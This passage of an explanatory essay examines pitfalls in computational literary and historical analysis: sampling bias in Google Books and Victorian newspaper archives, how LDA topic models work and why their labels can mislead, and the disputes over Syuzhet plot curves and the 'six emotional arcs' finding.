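The same test could not cover Spanish or German, because Google's list of datasets has a fiction set only for English. The rises in those two languages may not be independent support, since all three languages come from the same company's collection and a change in how Google obtained books could have affected them all. The sudden German jump in 2007 may be a response to the financial crisis, as Bollen and colleagues suggest, or it may reflect a change in Google's supply of books. Bollen and colleagues also point to high German levels around the two world wars as a sign that use of the phrases rises with real distress. That is reasonable evidence, though publishers printed fewer books in wartime and probably a different mix of them.

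The timing counts in their favour, because the American rise began in 1978, about two decades before the change in supply that Schmidt described. That change therefore cannot explain how the rise began. The subtraction test also makes it unlikely that labelled fiction produced most of the rise in English. It is still unclear how much of the rise came from other changes in the collection's make-up, which matters because the headline claim was about the psychology of whole societies. Counting the phrases separately within each subject class would be more informative. Broadstreet recommends a tool that Schmidt helped to build for the HathiTrust library. The tool can split word counts by Library of Congress class and place of publication.

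### Comparing an archive with a list of what was printed

The Google dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody outside the company can compare the collection with a list of everything that might have been in it. Such a list exists for Victorian newspapers. From 1846, Charles Mitchell published a *Newspaper Press Directory* for advertisers, which gave each paper's price, place of publication and declared politics. Beelen and colleagues used it to measure what is missing from the British Newspaper Archive, in a procedure they call an environmental scan.

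They converted scanned copies of the directories from 1846 to 1920 into a table with one row for each newspaper in each edition, and corrected a selection of them by hand. They then matched the roughly 1,600 titles in the archive as of 2021 to their entries in the table. This let them calculate what share of the papers listed in any year had been digitised, and check whether those papers differed from the rest.

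About 20% of newspaper titles had been digitised overall, but the share fell almost continuously from around 1860 because the number of newspapers grew much faster than the number digitised. After 1900, the number of digitised titles fell more steeply than the total number of newspapers, possibly because of copyright. London papers were less likely to be in the archive than provincial ones, which here include Scottish and Welsh papers.

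They sorted about 120 political descriptions into a few broad groups and compared each group's share of the archive with its share of the directories. Liberal papers were over-represented by about 10 percentage points for almost the whole period, and Conservative papers by less. Neutral and independent papers were under-represented, generally by around 5 points. The Liberal excess grew over time, so a word typical of Liberal papers could become more common in the archive without becoming more common in the press as a whole.

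Such a skew affects word counts only if the groups wrote differently, so Beelen and colleagues looked for the words that best distinguished the groups. "Temperance", "chapel" and "miners" were typical of Liberal papers, and "bishop", "gentry" and "acres" of Conservative ones. Neutral papers wrote far more about sport. A historian who used the archive to measure interest in football or the temperance movement would get a figure that partly depended on which papers had been scanned.

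The skew also depends on when a researcher obtained the data. Beelen and colleagues put the titles in the order they were digitised and found that the early projects had concentrated on party newspapers and largely ignored neutral ones. Those projects served universities and had aimed for long-running, serious papers from different regions, and the political bias was probably accidental. Neutral papers became much more common after roughly the first third of the titles had been digitised. By then the main customers were people researching their family or town. The early collections still circulate as separate datasets, so two scholars studying "the Victorian press" may be working with quite different samples.

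The method has limits because Mitchell left out several suffragette papers that the archive now counts as newspapers, and publishers sometimes exaggerated their papers' reach. The directories also list titles rather than copies, so a small weekly counts as much as a large daily. No reliable circulation figures exist after the 1850s to correct this.

### Can researchers correct for the bias?

Katherine Bode's 2020 article *Why You Can't Model Away Bias* rejects solutions of the kind that seem natural with a list like Mitchell's, such as giving more weight to the newspapers the archive lacks. Beelen and colleagues cite the article for the point that no literary sample can be ideal, and they reach a similar conclusion about newspapers. They offer the environmental scan as a way to understand a collection, not to repair it.

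Correcting for a collection's make-up is difficult mainly because it requires a target make-up, which no statistical rule can determine. Beelen and colleagues tried three targets. The proportional target gives each political group its share of the titles in the directories, and the equal target gives every group the same share. The third lies between the two and gives extra weight to small groups such as the radical press. The choice of target changes how the archive's bias appears to develop over time. Measured against the proportional target, the archive became less representative in the 1860s and recovered from 1870, but measured against the equal target, it became steadily more balanced over the century.

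Each target also has drawbacks. Most Victorians were working class, but few newspapers were written for them, so an archive that matched the directories perfectly would still reflect mainly the views of people with property. A target that gave every group equal weight would give tiny groups as much space as the largest. Weighting can also only multiply texts that exist, so it can't recover the views of a group that left almost nothing in print.

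A common reply is that a finding does not need a representative sample if it appears in several samples with different biases. *Diachronic semantic change in language* (2022) applied this idea to changes in word meaning by checking results from Google Books against the Corpus of Historical American English, which has only 400 million words but keeps the balance of genres steady across decades. Neither corpus is clearly better, because Google's mix of genres drifts, while the smaller corpus's fixed mix cannot reflect real changes in what people liked to read. But the growth of academic writing in Google Books cannot explain a result that also appears in the smaller corpus.

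*Birth of the cool* (Morin and Acerbi, 2017) reported that emotional words had declined in English-language fiction over about two centuries, both in Google Books and in two other fiction collections with detailed records for each book. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (2021), which shares an author with the depression paper, studied words linked to reasoning and intuition. It acknowledges that library policies and Google's choices may have biased its trends, but it reports the same trends in the *New York Times*, and in both fiction and the remaining books.

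Such agreement is stronger evidence when the samples differ more. Apart from sampling error, two estimates of the same thing agree when their biases are small, but also when their biases are large and similar. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* (2019) recalculated its results with older versions of the Google data and largely confirmed them. This is a sensible check for errors in a single version, but the versions share many of the same books and much of the same bias. The *New York Times* is a much better test because its content never depended on what libraries bought or on Google's agreements with publishers. It could still mislead if the newspaper's balance of news, opinion and features changed in the same direction.

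Bode's argument and the reply to it apply to different claims. Agreement between samples can support a claim about the direction of a trend, such as that emotional words became rarer in published fiction. It gives much weaker support to a claim about amounts, such as what share of all Victorian newspaper text dealt with religion, because a claim of that kind depends on what "all" includes. Every corpus in this debate also consists of writing that somebody chose to publish, so even perfect agreement among them would be evidence about print, and only indirectly about how depressed, emotional or rational a society was.

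## Does a topic model measure what its labels say?

No single word stands for a theme such as farming or religion, so scholars who want to follow one through a large collection may use a topic model. The model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. A researcher then names the groups and may chart them over time. Misread words and changes in the collection's make-up can distort such a chart, just as they distort word counts. But even with clean text and a stable collection, the name may not describe what the group contains.

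### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The most widely used topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which the computer scientist David Blei and colleagues described in 2003. It rests on an imaginary account of how documents come about. Schröter and Du (2022), in *Validating Topic Modeling as a Method of Analyzing Sujet and Theme*, summarise it roughly as follows:

1. The collection has a fixed set of topics. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary.
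2. Each document gets a random mix of topics, such as 80% of one and 20% of another.
3. To produce each word, the process draws a topic from the document's mix and then draws a word from that topic.

This account is useful because software can work backwards from it, even though it ignores word order and nobody writes this way. Given only the documents, the software estimates the probability of each word in each topic and the share of each topic in each document.

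The researcher has to choose the number of topics. The linguist Anna Shadrova, in *Topic models do not model topics* (2021), compares this to sorting one's belongings into drawers. Any number of drawers will work, but some numbers give more useful groups than others.

MALLET, the program most humanists use, starts by assigning every word in every document to a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each of them. The chance that a word goes to a given topic is proportional to:

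(words in this document already in the topic + α) × (uses of this word already in the topic + β) / (all words in the topic + Vβ)

V is the number of words in the vocabulary, and α and β are small constants that keep every probability above zero. The first factor is larger for topics that are already common in the document, and the rest is larger for topics that already contain the word. After many passes, words that share documents tend to collect in the same topics.

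Take four invented documents and two topics:

| Document | Words |
|---|---|
| 1 | river, boat, fish, river, bank |
| 2 | boat, river, fish, boat |
| 3 | loan, money, loan, bank |
| 4 | money, loan, money, bank |

Suppose after some passes topic 1 holds all the words about rivers and topic 2 holds everything in documents 3 and 4. The program must then place "bank" in document 1, where it means the side of a river. With α and β both set to 0.1, the value for topic 1 is 4.1 × 0.1 / 8.6 = 0.048, and the value for topic 2 is 0.1 × 2.1 / 8.6 = 0.024, so the word has a 66% chance of joining the river topic. If the researcher raises α to 0.5, the chance falls to 30%.

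If "bank" is in topic 2, that topic's leading words are "loan", "money" and "bank". Most people would call it "finance", and the model would then assign about a fifth of document 1 to finance. The program prints only numbered lists of words. A person chooses the name, usually after looking at the top five to twenty words, and every later claim about "finance" depends on that choice.

### Topics fitted to ships' positions

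A real topic assigns probabilities to thousands of words, so it is hard to see all at once. In *Words Alone* (2013), the historian Benjamin Schmidt, who later disputed the surge in depressive language, avoided this problem by fitting topics to data he could plot on a map. He used the logbooks of nineteenth-century American ships, treating each voyage as a document and each day's position, recorded to a tenth of a degree, as a word. This gave him about 11,000 documents and 600,000 words.

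A model with 25 topics did well, and several of its topics matched known whaling grounds. A model with nine topics looked reasonable until Schmidt marked the ten most common positions in each topic, the equivalent of the top ten words. One topic stretched from New York to Rio de Janeiro, though its top ten positions suggested the Gulf of Mexico. Another combined the shipping route between the American east coast and England with whaling in the Pacific. Seven of its top ten positions lay on the Atlantic route and none in the whaling grounds, so Schmidt might have labelled it "transatlantic shipping", and a chart of the topic would then have shown an increase in that shipping whenever more whalers sailed from Hawaii.

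The top words can therefore leave out a large part of a topic, and readers can't tell from the list that anything is missing. The demonstration does not show how often this happens with text. Schmidt called it an extreme test and believed that words work better than map points (blog post *How not to topic model*, 2013). But specialists in information retrieval already knew that topic models often merge unrelated subjects. The error is obvious on a map, but a scholar reading a list of words might look for a hidden connection between them.

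### Topics whose words change over time

LDA gives each topic one set of word probabilities for the whole period, even though vocabulary changes over time. To see how the model fits these changes, Schmidt used MALLET's default settings to fit 125 topics to the 3,500 longest articles in *PMLA*, a long-running journal of literary scholarship. Schmidt then split the words assigned to each topic into an earlier and a later half and compared the top words in each.

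One topic had the top words "grant", "state", "twain", "language", "foreign", "bs" and "teachers". It looked like it was about education in the United States. In the half before 1959, it seemed to be about land-grant universities, and the degrees "BS" and "BA" ranked third and fourth. In the later half, it was about Mark Twain, and the two degrees ranked 115th and 570th. A graph of such a topic's prevalence could stay level for a century while one subject replaced another.

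Schmidt picked this example because it was among the worst of about 70 English-language topics. Twelve topics chosen at random were steadier, but some changed too. For example, a topic about Italy heavily featured the British Museum before 1924 and Dante and Petrarch afterwards.

The opposite problem also occurred, when one word moved between topics. Before 1960 the model put "represent" and its variants mostly in three topics, but from 1980 it put them overwhelmingly in one, led by "language", "narrative", "text" and "trans" (which came from footnotes). Schmidt thought the best label for this topic might be "generic 1980s literary language", which would make it circular to report that the topic peaked in the 1980s.

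Some newer models let topics vary over time, but they build in assumptions about historical change. Topics over Time, for example, fits each topic's rise and fall to a smooth curve. Schmidt points out that a Cold War topic in such a model will include words from before 1945, because the curve cannot start suddenly.

### Do the top words belong together?

Schmidt's examples show that labels can fail, but not how often topics make sense to readers. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, had already devised a way to measure this. They fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. For each topic they tested, they took the five most probable words and added an "intruder", a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked eight online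 workers which one did not belong. A random guess would be right one time in six.

Most people found the intruder added to a topic with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". For another topic, with the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the model's own words for that topic.

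In a companion test, workers read the title and opening sentences of an article and had to pick out, from four topics, the one the model had not assigned to it. This was easy for an article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but hard for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

Before this experiment, researchers usually judged topic models by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents. Chang and colleagues found that models that predicted better tended to produce topics that people found harder to interpret, and the model that usually predicted best did worst with the human judges.

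Human tests are slow and expensive, so developers replaced them with automatic coherence scores. The usual one is based on how often two words, a and b, occur near each other in a large reference collection:

score = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a, b) is the probability of finding both words in the same short stretch of text, often ten words long. The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they only ever occur together. A topic's coherence is the average score over all pairs of its top words. As an earlier section described, coherence can rise as text recognition gets worse. It also has other faults.

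In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) compared coherence scores with human judgment for LDA and two newer neural models. They fitted each model with 50 topics to Wikipedia and to the *New York Times*. At least fifteen people then judged each sampled topic, either by finding an intruder word or by rating how closely the words were related. One of the neural models had clearly the highest automatic score. People did somewhat better at finding intruders in that model's topics, but their ratings favoured LDA. In simulations, even the best automatic scores indicated that one set of topics was superior about a fifth of the time when human judges saw no meaningful difference.

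One reason is that coherence scores tend to be higher for obscure topics, because rare technical terms often appear side by side. People knew the words in the winning model's topics only about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models.

The human tests were also sometimes wrong. One *New York Times* topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed" and "broker", and only 23% of people found the intruder. The words come from the paper's property listings, but someone who doesn't know the paper has little reason to connect "taxes" with "bedroom".

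Even a perfect score on these tests is little evidence that a topic's label is right. Word intrusion and coherence measure whether the top words belong together, and Schmidt's "transatlantic shipping" topic could have done well on either. Some researchers now use language models to name and rate topics, but a model given only the top words has the same incomplete evidence as a person who reads nothing else. *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026) describes a study in which a language model drafted labels from keywords and people corrected them. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) reports agreement of 0.895, where 1 is perfect, between a language model's and humans' ratings of label fit. But *ProxAnn* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to automate the intrusion tests covered only the top words and had mixed success in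 matching human judgments.

### Comparing labels with the documents

In *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, Gillings and Hardie (2022) tested "eyeballing", their term for the usual practice of naming topics from their top words. They compared the resulting labels with ones they wrote after closely reading sample documents. The labels from close reading were more detailed and accurate than those from eyeballing, which were incomplete or wrong. The labels also depended heavily on the analyst's specialist knowledge. The standard practice of removing very common words such as "the" before fitting the model drastically changed the outcome.

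Shadrova, who cited the study before it was published, reports that the texts were news articles and that the two methods agreed on only one topic in twenty, "wind farm development in Scotland". A topic that looked like "farming and agriculture" turned out to be about environmentally friendly shopping, and one that looked like "community" was about terrorism. The one-in-twenty figure overstates the disagreement, because some of the mismatches were matters of detail. "Wildlife" became "endangered or extinct wildlife", which is a better label for the same subject. But a scholar who charted the "community" topic would have drawn a false conclusion.

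A topic may fail as a measure even when its label fits its words. Schröter and Du tested this with about 100 nineteenth-century German novellas, which they had coded by hand for setting and for romantic love. They looked through a topic model for topics that seemed to match these categories. The best candidate for a village setting began with the German words for "village", "house", "man", "servant", "people", "field" and "forest", and few readers would have questioned the label.

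They then checked whether a novella's share of the topic could predict the hand coding. They compared groups of equal size, so guessing would be right half the time. For two of the three features, they also tested a simpler measure, the share of a novella's words that appeared on a list. To make the list, they chose some obvious words and used a language model to add related ones.

| Feature coded by hand | Measure | Accuracy | P value for the difference between groups |
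|---|---|---|---|
| Village setting (against urban) | Best-looking village topic | 51% | 0.06 |
| Village setting | Two other candidate topics | 40%, 40% | 0.22, 0.58 |
| Village setting | Word list | 62% | 0.004 |
| Set in France, Italy or Spain | Word list | 79% | below 0.001 |
| Romantic love | Three candidate topics | 40%, 63%, 63% | 0.56, 0.004, 0.002 |

The village topic was about as accurate as a coin toss. No topic matched a setting in France, Italy or Spain, because place names were too rare and too unevenly spread to form one. Yet a single mention of Naples can be strong evidence of where a story takes place. Two of the three love topics carried some information and the third carried none, although all three had looked promising as lists of words.

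The test was small, covered one kind of text and used an untuned model, so it does not show that topics generally fail. The village setting may also be hard for any method of this type to detect, since a classifier that used the 5,000 most frequent words reached only 40%. But the result does show that a topic's convincing list of words is poor evidence that the topic measures what its label describes, and that a plain word list can be a better measure.

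Schröter and Du suggest that topic models suit some subjects better than others. A seafaring story uses words for ships and weather on almost every page, so a topic model can detect it. A claim such as "this novella is about the conflict between love and social constraint" is an interpretation of the whole work, and no list of words expresses it. Counts of place names can also mislead about setting. In *Madame Bovary*, Paris accounts for about a fifth of the mentions of the three main places, yet the heroine only dreams of it and none of the story is set there.

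### The case that topic models do not model topics

Shadrova argues that such failures follow from the nature of topic models. If a sentence reports that a king died and that a queen died after him, a linguist may say its topics are the king and the queen, a literary scholar may say its theme is grief, and a social scientist may file it under royalty or death. Each answer depends on the reader's purpose and knowledge of the world as well as the words, whereas LDA finds words that occur in the same documents. No theory in linguistics links a given degree of statistical grouping to a given theme.

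Shadrova also argues that a topic's share of a corpus does not measure how much the corpus is about a subject. A topic's word list might begin with "news", "journalist", "TV", "station", "broadcast", "report", "article", "host", "radio" and "cat". Most people would overlook "cat" and label the topic "media", but the model's estimate of the topic's share still includes uses of "cat". If "food", "bed" and "dog" come next on the list, part of the reported interest in the media is interest in pets.

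Changes in language can produce an apparent trend in a topic model's results. People use several names for something new until one becomes standard, and new words keep entering the language. A model may put the different names in different topics, so a field can seem to become more varied even if its subjects do not. Studies often report growing variety, and Shadrova suspects that some of it is an artifact of these changes in language.

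The results also depend on choices and on chance. Shadrova cites a study of more than 3,000 decisions of Germany's constitutional court, in which adding ten texts greatly changed the topics and their shares. Researchers usually try several numbers of topics and stop when the word lists look sensible. This invites confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) and apophenia (seeing meaning in random patterns).

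Schmidt found a topic that joined land-grant universities to Mark Twain, and could quickly think of reasons for the link: Twain wrote about states that have such universities, and he helped publish Ulysses Grant's autobiography. Neither fact explains why a literary journal would treat the two as one subject.

Some of Shadrova's points are weaker. Shadrova objects that a common setting, which keeps only the 10,000 most frequent words, would discard 83% of the different words in the German court's decisions. But most of those words are very rare, so they make up a much smaller share of the running text. Shadrova also calculates that one corpus could yield 50,000 models, far too many to compare, by assuming that each run grows from a single starting word. MALLET does not work that way, and researchers can check whether a particular finding holds when the starting point changes without inspecting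 every possible model.

Most topics group words that people can see are related. Hoyle and colleagues report that people in Chang and colleagues' experiment found the intruder word in LDA topics about 80% of the time, far more often than they would have by guessing. The greater danger is that a reader will give these related words a name that claims too much.

### What topic models are good for

Schröter and Du accept much of the criticism but think Shadrova's standard is too strict. A topic can be useful without being the same thing as a theme. People trust a thermometer because the length of its column of liquid closely follows temperature. Similarly, researchers can test whether a topic's share rises and falls with a theme that readers have identified independently. If it does, the topic can serve as a measure of that theme in that kind of text.

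The case for using topic models to explore a collection is stronger. Blei's group described LDA mainly as a way to browse large collections, and Chang and colleagues concluded that their results supported this use. Schmidt points out that errors do little harm in browsing, because a reader who opens a misfiled document skips it. But when a researcher plots a topic over time, nobody opens the misfiled documents, so they become part of the trend.

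Even Shadrova accepts some uses of topic models. One study pointed to the continuing variety of topics in history journals to counter a claim that the journals had narrowed to women's history. This required only evidence of variety, so the exact meaning of each topic mattered little. Another study used a topic model to collect legal vocabulary and then built its categories from expert knowledge.

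### Twenty years without a standard test

Researchers have not agreed on how to validate a topic model. *Beyond standardization* (Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 789 studies published between January 2004 and March 2022 and found 445 differently described validation methods. After merging duplicates and dropping rare methods, the review sorted the remaining 32 into eight groups. The table gives the four most common groups and one other, with separate figures for studies that answered a question about society and studies that developed methods. Some studies did both.

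| Type of validation | All studies | Studies of society | Studies of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing several models | 61% | 37% | 78% |
| Judging the topics from the model's own output | 54% | 77% | 38% |
| Measuring errors against a standard, often hand-coded texts | 45% | 23% | 60% |
| Using the topics in a further task, such as a regression | 41% | 49% | 36% |
| Judging the topics against outside information, such as known events | 22% | 32% | 15% |

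The studies that drew conclusions about society were thus the least likely to measure errors against a standard. The average study used four methods, but the combinations varied as much at the end of the period as they had a decade earlier. The review included only studies that mentioned validation, so it cannot show how many studies skipped validation.

Validation practice may appear to have worsened largely because the mix of studies changed, as with the false trends in Google Books. The share of studies that measured errors fell from about 60% in 2011 to a third in 2022, while the share that judged topics from the model's own output rose from under 40% to almost 70%. Over the same period, applied work grew and work on methods levelled off. If applied studies had gone from none of the field to 72% of it, and validation practices had stayed the same within each group, the first share would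 have fallen from 60% to 33% and the second would have risen from 38% to 66%.

Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues do not think a single standard would help, because a model that summarises documents well may track a theme poorly. They ask researchers to choose tests that suit how the model will be used and to explain the choice. They also warn against using the same result to validate a topic and to test a hypothesis. For example, if a researcher accepts a topic as "war" because it peaks in wartime, the peak cannot also be evidence that newspapers wrote more about war.

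### Checks that answer the criticism

A researcher can test whether a topic is stable by refitting the model with different random starting points, a few more or fewer topics, and some documents left out, then checking whether the same topic appears and follows the same course. Only 11 of the 40 papers on neural topic models that Hoyle and colleagues surveyed reported repeated runs or significance tests. A stable topic may still be an artifact of the scans or the collection, because every run uses them.

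Reading the documents behind a topic is the best protection against a wrong name. The sample should include documents with a moderate share of the topic as well as those with the highest share, because a topic can merge several subjects, and one of them may dominate only some of the documents. It also helps to read far down the topic's word list and to involve someone who knows the field. Readers who name the topic before seeing its top words are less likely to look for what the list suggests.

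Hand-coded texts can show whether the topic works as a measure. The coders need to decide what counts as the theme before they see any topics, and two of them should agree on most texts. Schröter and Du recommend two separate sets of coded texts, one for choosing the settings and the topic and one for the final test. With only one set, a researcher who tries many topics will eventually find one that fits by luck. It is also useful to compare the topic with a simple word list, because a topic that measures the theme no better than the list adds little.

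For a claim about change, each of these checks has to cover every period. A topic that captures a larger share of the village scenes in later novels than in early ones will create a false rise, as uneven text recognition does. Splitting a topic's words by date, as Schmidt did, takes little extra work and exposes topics whose subject changes partway through. In those cases, charting a few well-chosen words is safer because more people can spot the mistakes. In Schmidt's example, a word chart seems to show Istanbul rising from obscurity around 1930. Anyone who knows Turkish history can explain that the city had previously appeared in English books as Constantinople.

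## When does an interpretation claim more than the pattern supports?

A finding about a large body of texts usually contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a pattern exists, for example that the scores of certain words rise and fall over a book. Repeating the analysis and comparing the pattern with what chance would produce can support this claim. The second is that the scores measure a concept, such as happiness or plot. Independent judgements of the concept, such as hand-coded texts, can support that. The third is an explanation, such as that readers prefer one kind of plot. To support it, a researcher has to show that it fits the data better than rival explanations.

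Researchers often collect plenty of evidence for a pattern and then treat it as evidence for their explanation of it. Even a stable, well-named topic may become more common for a reason nobody has considered. In a long dispute over the shapes of story plots, critics challenged all three kinds of claim.

### The plot curves of Syuzhet

In February 2015, the literary scholar Matthew Jockers released Syuzhet, a free program that draws the emotional course of a novel as a curve. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut had suggested that stories have simple shapes that computers could work with, such as a fall into trouble followed by a recovery. Jockers concluded that novels share "six, or possibly seven, archetypal plot shapes". Annie Swafford challenged this conclusion in March in *Problems with the Syuzhet Package*.

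The program first gives every sentence a score, such as a positive number for "I'm happy" and a negative one for "This is terrible." The scores fluctuate too much to read as a curve, so the program smooths them with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves. The longest wave completes one cycle over the whole book, the next completes two, and so on. A low-pass filter then keeps the longest waves and discards the rest. Jockers set the default to three components after trial and error, because higher settings gave more complicated curves and he wanted a simple curve.

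A curve made from a few long waves can have only broad, rounded humps, whatever the text contains. It cannot reproduce a short, sharp dip, so it rises too high on either side, an effect engineers call ringing. Swafford demonstrated this on James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, which Syuzhet had drawn as a fall and a recovery. When Swafford set every score to zero except those of a few sentences in the exact middle, the program still drew much the same curve, with cheerful stretches about a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, where the text was now neutral.

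Jockers admitted that these humps were not in the story but thought the curve was a reasonable approximation, because Vonnegut's shapes are relative and a neutral passage is cheerful compared with a bleak one. A much higher filter setting removed the ringing but made the curves of real novels too jagged to read.

Jockers had a better answer to Swafford's test of setting the last third of the novel to zero, which had hardly changed the curve. He pointed out that the last third was almost neutral already, with an average score of −0.05. When he made it strongly positive instead, the curve changed a lot. Neutralising the bleak middle third moved the low point to an earlier crisis. The text therefore did influence the curve, but these tests could not show which parts of a curve came from the text and which came from the filter.

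### Why every plot ended where it began

In *Commodius vici of recirculation*, Benjamin Schmidt (2015) then pointed out a more basic problem. The method forces the end of a plot to line up with its beginning, because each wave completes a whole number of cycles and so has the same height on the last page as on the first.

The effect is easy to calculate for an invented story whose scores climb in a straight line from −5 to 5. If a filter keeps the three longest waves, the result is:

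smoothed score = −(10/π) × [sin(2πx) + ½ sin(4πx) + ⅓ sin(6πx)]

Here x runs from 0 on the first page to 1 on the last. All three sines are zero at both ends, so the curve starts at 0 instead of −5. It falls to −4.6 an eighth of the way through, climbs to 4.6 at seven-eighths and drops back to 0, even though things only improve in the story.

Schmidt put such a straight line through Syuzhet and got a wavy curve. The same thing happened with real texts. With ordinary smoothing, American presidents' State of the Union addresses ended happier or sadder than they began, but with Syuzhet's filter they ended almost where they started. Jockers's basic plots also began and ended at about the same emotional level, which Schmidt attributed to the filter. They could not include a rags-to-riches story or one that goes from bad to worse.

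At Schmidt's suggestion, Jockers tried the filter on *Madame Bovary*, whose heroine is ruined and dies. The filtered curve rose at the end. Jockers then abandoned the filter in a post that ended "RIP low-pass filter". Within days, people who worked in signal processing wrote that abandoning it was premature, and Jockers later added an option that one of them had written to reduce the distortion at the ends of the curve.

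Some of the criticism applied mainly to extreme cases. The literary scholar Underwood (2015), in *why its hard for syuzhet to be right or wrong yet*, reported that only very large outliers broke the filter and that real novels might cause less trouble. But Underwood guessed that such a filter would be useful only to someone who already had strong reasons to think that plots rise and fall at a particular wavelength.

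In *Messy Data and Faulty Tools* (2016), Swafford blamed the late discovery of the problem on a lack of expert review. Scholars had praised the program on Twitter without examining its method or code, although in extreme cases it could show an emotional high at a novel's lowest point. Schmidt was less sure that more testing was the answer. In *Do Digital Humanists Need to Understand Algorithms?* (2016), Schmidt wrote that *Madame Bovary* was a deliberate choice, made without reading the novel, because anyone who knew that a Fourier transform assumes a repeating signal could predict that it would fail on tragedies.

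The dispute removed the evidence for the six shapes but didn't settle whether sentiment measures plot. Jockers had called that assumption a gamble from the start. Vonnegut wrote about good and ill fortune, which may not match cheerful and gloomy words.

### Do stories have six emotional arcs?

A year later, Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) reached a similar number with a different method in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*. They took 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and slid a 10,000-word window through each one, scoring the text in the window with a list of words rated for happiness. They needed a long window because such lists usually do worse than guessing on single sentences.

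Reagan and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the curve that accounts for the most variation among the books, then the curve that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Unlike Jockers's filter, SVD does not require the curves to be waves. The three leading curves and their mirror images gave six arcs: rise, fall, fall–rise, rise–fall, rise–fall–rise and fall–rise–fall. Two other methods of grouping the books gave broadly similar arcs. The team treated this agreement as confirmation, but all three methods started from the same smoothed scores, so any artifact of the smoothing would affect them all.

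To test whether the arcs were artifacts, they repeated the analysis on two kinds of scrambled text: each book with its words in random order, and nonsense from a program that had learned which words tend to follow one another in that book. The scrambled texts gave much weaker curves and less distinct groups.

The randomly ordered version of a book contains the same words as the original and is smoothed over the same window, so the comparison makes it unlikely that vocabulary and smoothing alone account for the strength of the arcs. It is poor evidence for basic plots, however, because scrambling destroys every kind of order, including the tendency of neighbouring pages to share a mood. In *Plot arceology 2016*, Schmidt (2016) compared this reasoning to claiming that one can predict the stock market because prices are more regular than random digits. Schmidt wanted a comparison with a random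 walk, in which each passage keeps the mood of the previous one, plus a random change.

Reagan and colleagues rejected a random walk because they thought scrambled text better represented a story without a coherent plot. Scrambling the text is a reasonable way to test whether word order matters. But if random walks produce the same arcs, the arcs are evidence only of gradual changes in mood.

Enderle ran this comparison in *A Plot of Brownian Noise*, a response to an earlier version of the paper. SVD of 2,000 random walks gave leading curves almost identical to the published ones. Random walks produce these curves because they differ from one another mainly in how they drift over long stretches, and slow, sine-like waves summarise such drift best. The Kolář lab in Prague also connected the six arcs with this property of random walks, which the physicist Berk Hess had described years before.

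Enderle reproduced the gap between real and scrambled books by dividing the random walks by ten, which gave weaker curves and groups that were closer together, as in the paper. Enderle then built a dataset that did contain basic plots by adding random walks to three arbitrary shapes. SVD of these data gave visibly irregular curves, unlike the clean waves from the Gutenberg books. If those books share a few basic shapes, the shapes must closely resemble the waves that random walks alone produce.

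The evidence against the six arcs has gaps too. Enderle did not try to reproduce one of the three methods, and could not establish whether the books' raw scores behave like random walks. With a long enough window, smoothing turns even white noise into the same waves. Enderle estimated from the paper's charts that the average book had at least 50,000 words. If the average was only 20,000, the window would cover half a book, and Enderle thought readers should then disregard the results.

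A match with random walks would not prove that plots are random either. In *The efficient plots hypothesis* (2016), Schmidt suggested, half in jest, that good writers keep readers unsure whether things are about to get better or worse. The curves would then look random even though the author had planned every turn. We therefore cannot tell from the curves alone whether they reflect careful suspense or no plot structure at all.

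Some of the texts may also have lacked plots. In a spot check of 50 texts from the earlier version, Schmidt counted 20 novels or short stories, 12 collections and 18 works of non-fiction. The published version selected books partly by library classification, which should have helped, but one of its two best examples of "rags to riches" was *Oscar Wilde, Art and Morality*, a defence of Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*.

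Reagan and colleagues warn that an emotional arc is not a plot, but they are less cautious about explaining why some books succeed. They found that books with certain arcs had more downloads and took this to suggest that readers' emotional experience strongly affects how stories spread. An author's fame or a place on school reading lists could produce the same difference. The researchers note that a few very popular books influenced the result and that downloads are only a rough measure of success.

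Underwood reported a more direct check of the measure in a comment on Schmidt's post. An informal attempt to tell Shakespeare's tragedies from his comedies by their sentiment curves gave no significant result. If the curves can't separate those two genres, they probably can't measure plot.

### Nan Z. Da's case against computational literary studies

In 2019, Nan Z. Da published a much broader attack, *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies*, in *Critical Inquiry*. Da argued that the field's results are either robust but obvious or striking but not robust. Da re-examined a selection of prominent studies and sorted their failures into two groups. Some studies presented the lack of a statistical result as a finding, and others drew wrong conclusions from the results they had.

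Da complained that topic models are unstable, because their topics can change when a small share of the documents is left out. Da also criticised Underwood's study of how well a statistical model could recognise detective fiction from different periods. All fiction changes over time, so Da wanted earlier and later detective stories compared with other fiction from their own periods. Otherwise Underwood might confuse the history of the genre with the history of fiction in general.

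*Critical Inquiry* held an online forum on the essay that spring. Scholars whose work Da had criticised replied that the essay misdescribed their studies and contained technical errors of its own. Respondents also questioned whether a few chosen studies could represent a whole field. Underwood argued in a further reply in 2020 that the disagreement was mainly about theory, and Da answered in the same issue.

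An error in one of Da's re-analyses weakens the case against that study but does not show that the study is right. The charge of fragility is true of some methods, and there is evidence for it independent of Da. The topic model of German court decisions was unstable, and Syuzhet's shapes depended on its filter. The charge that conclusions go beyond the statistics is also true in some cases, including the claim about downloads.

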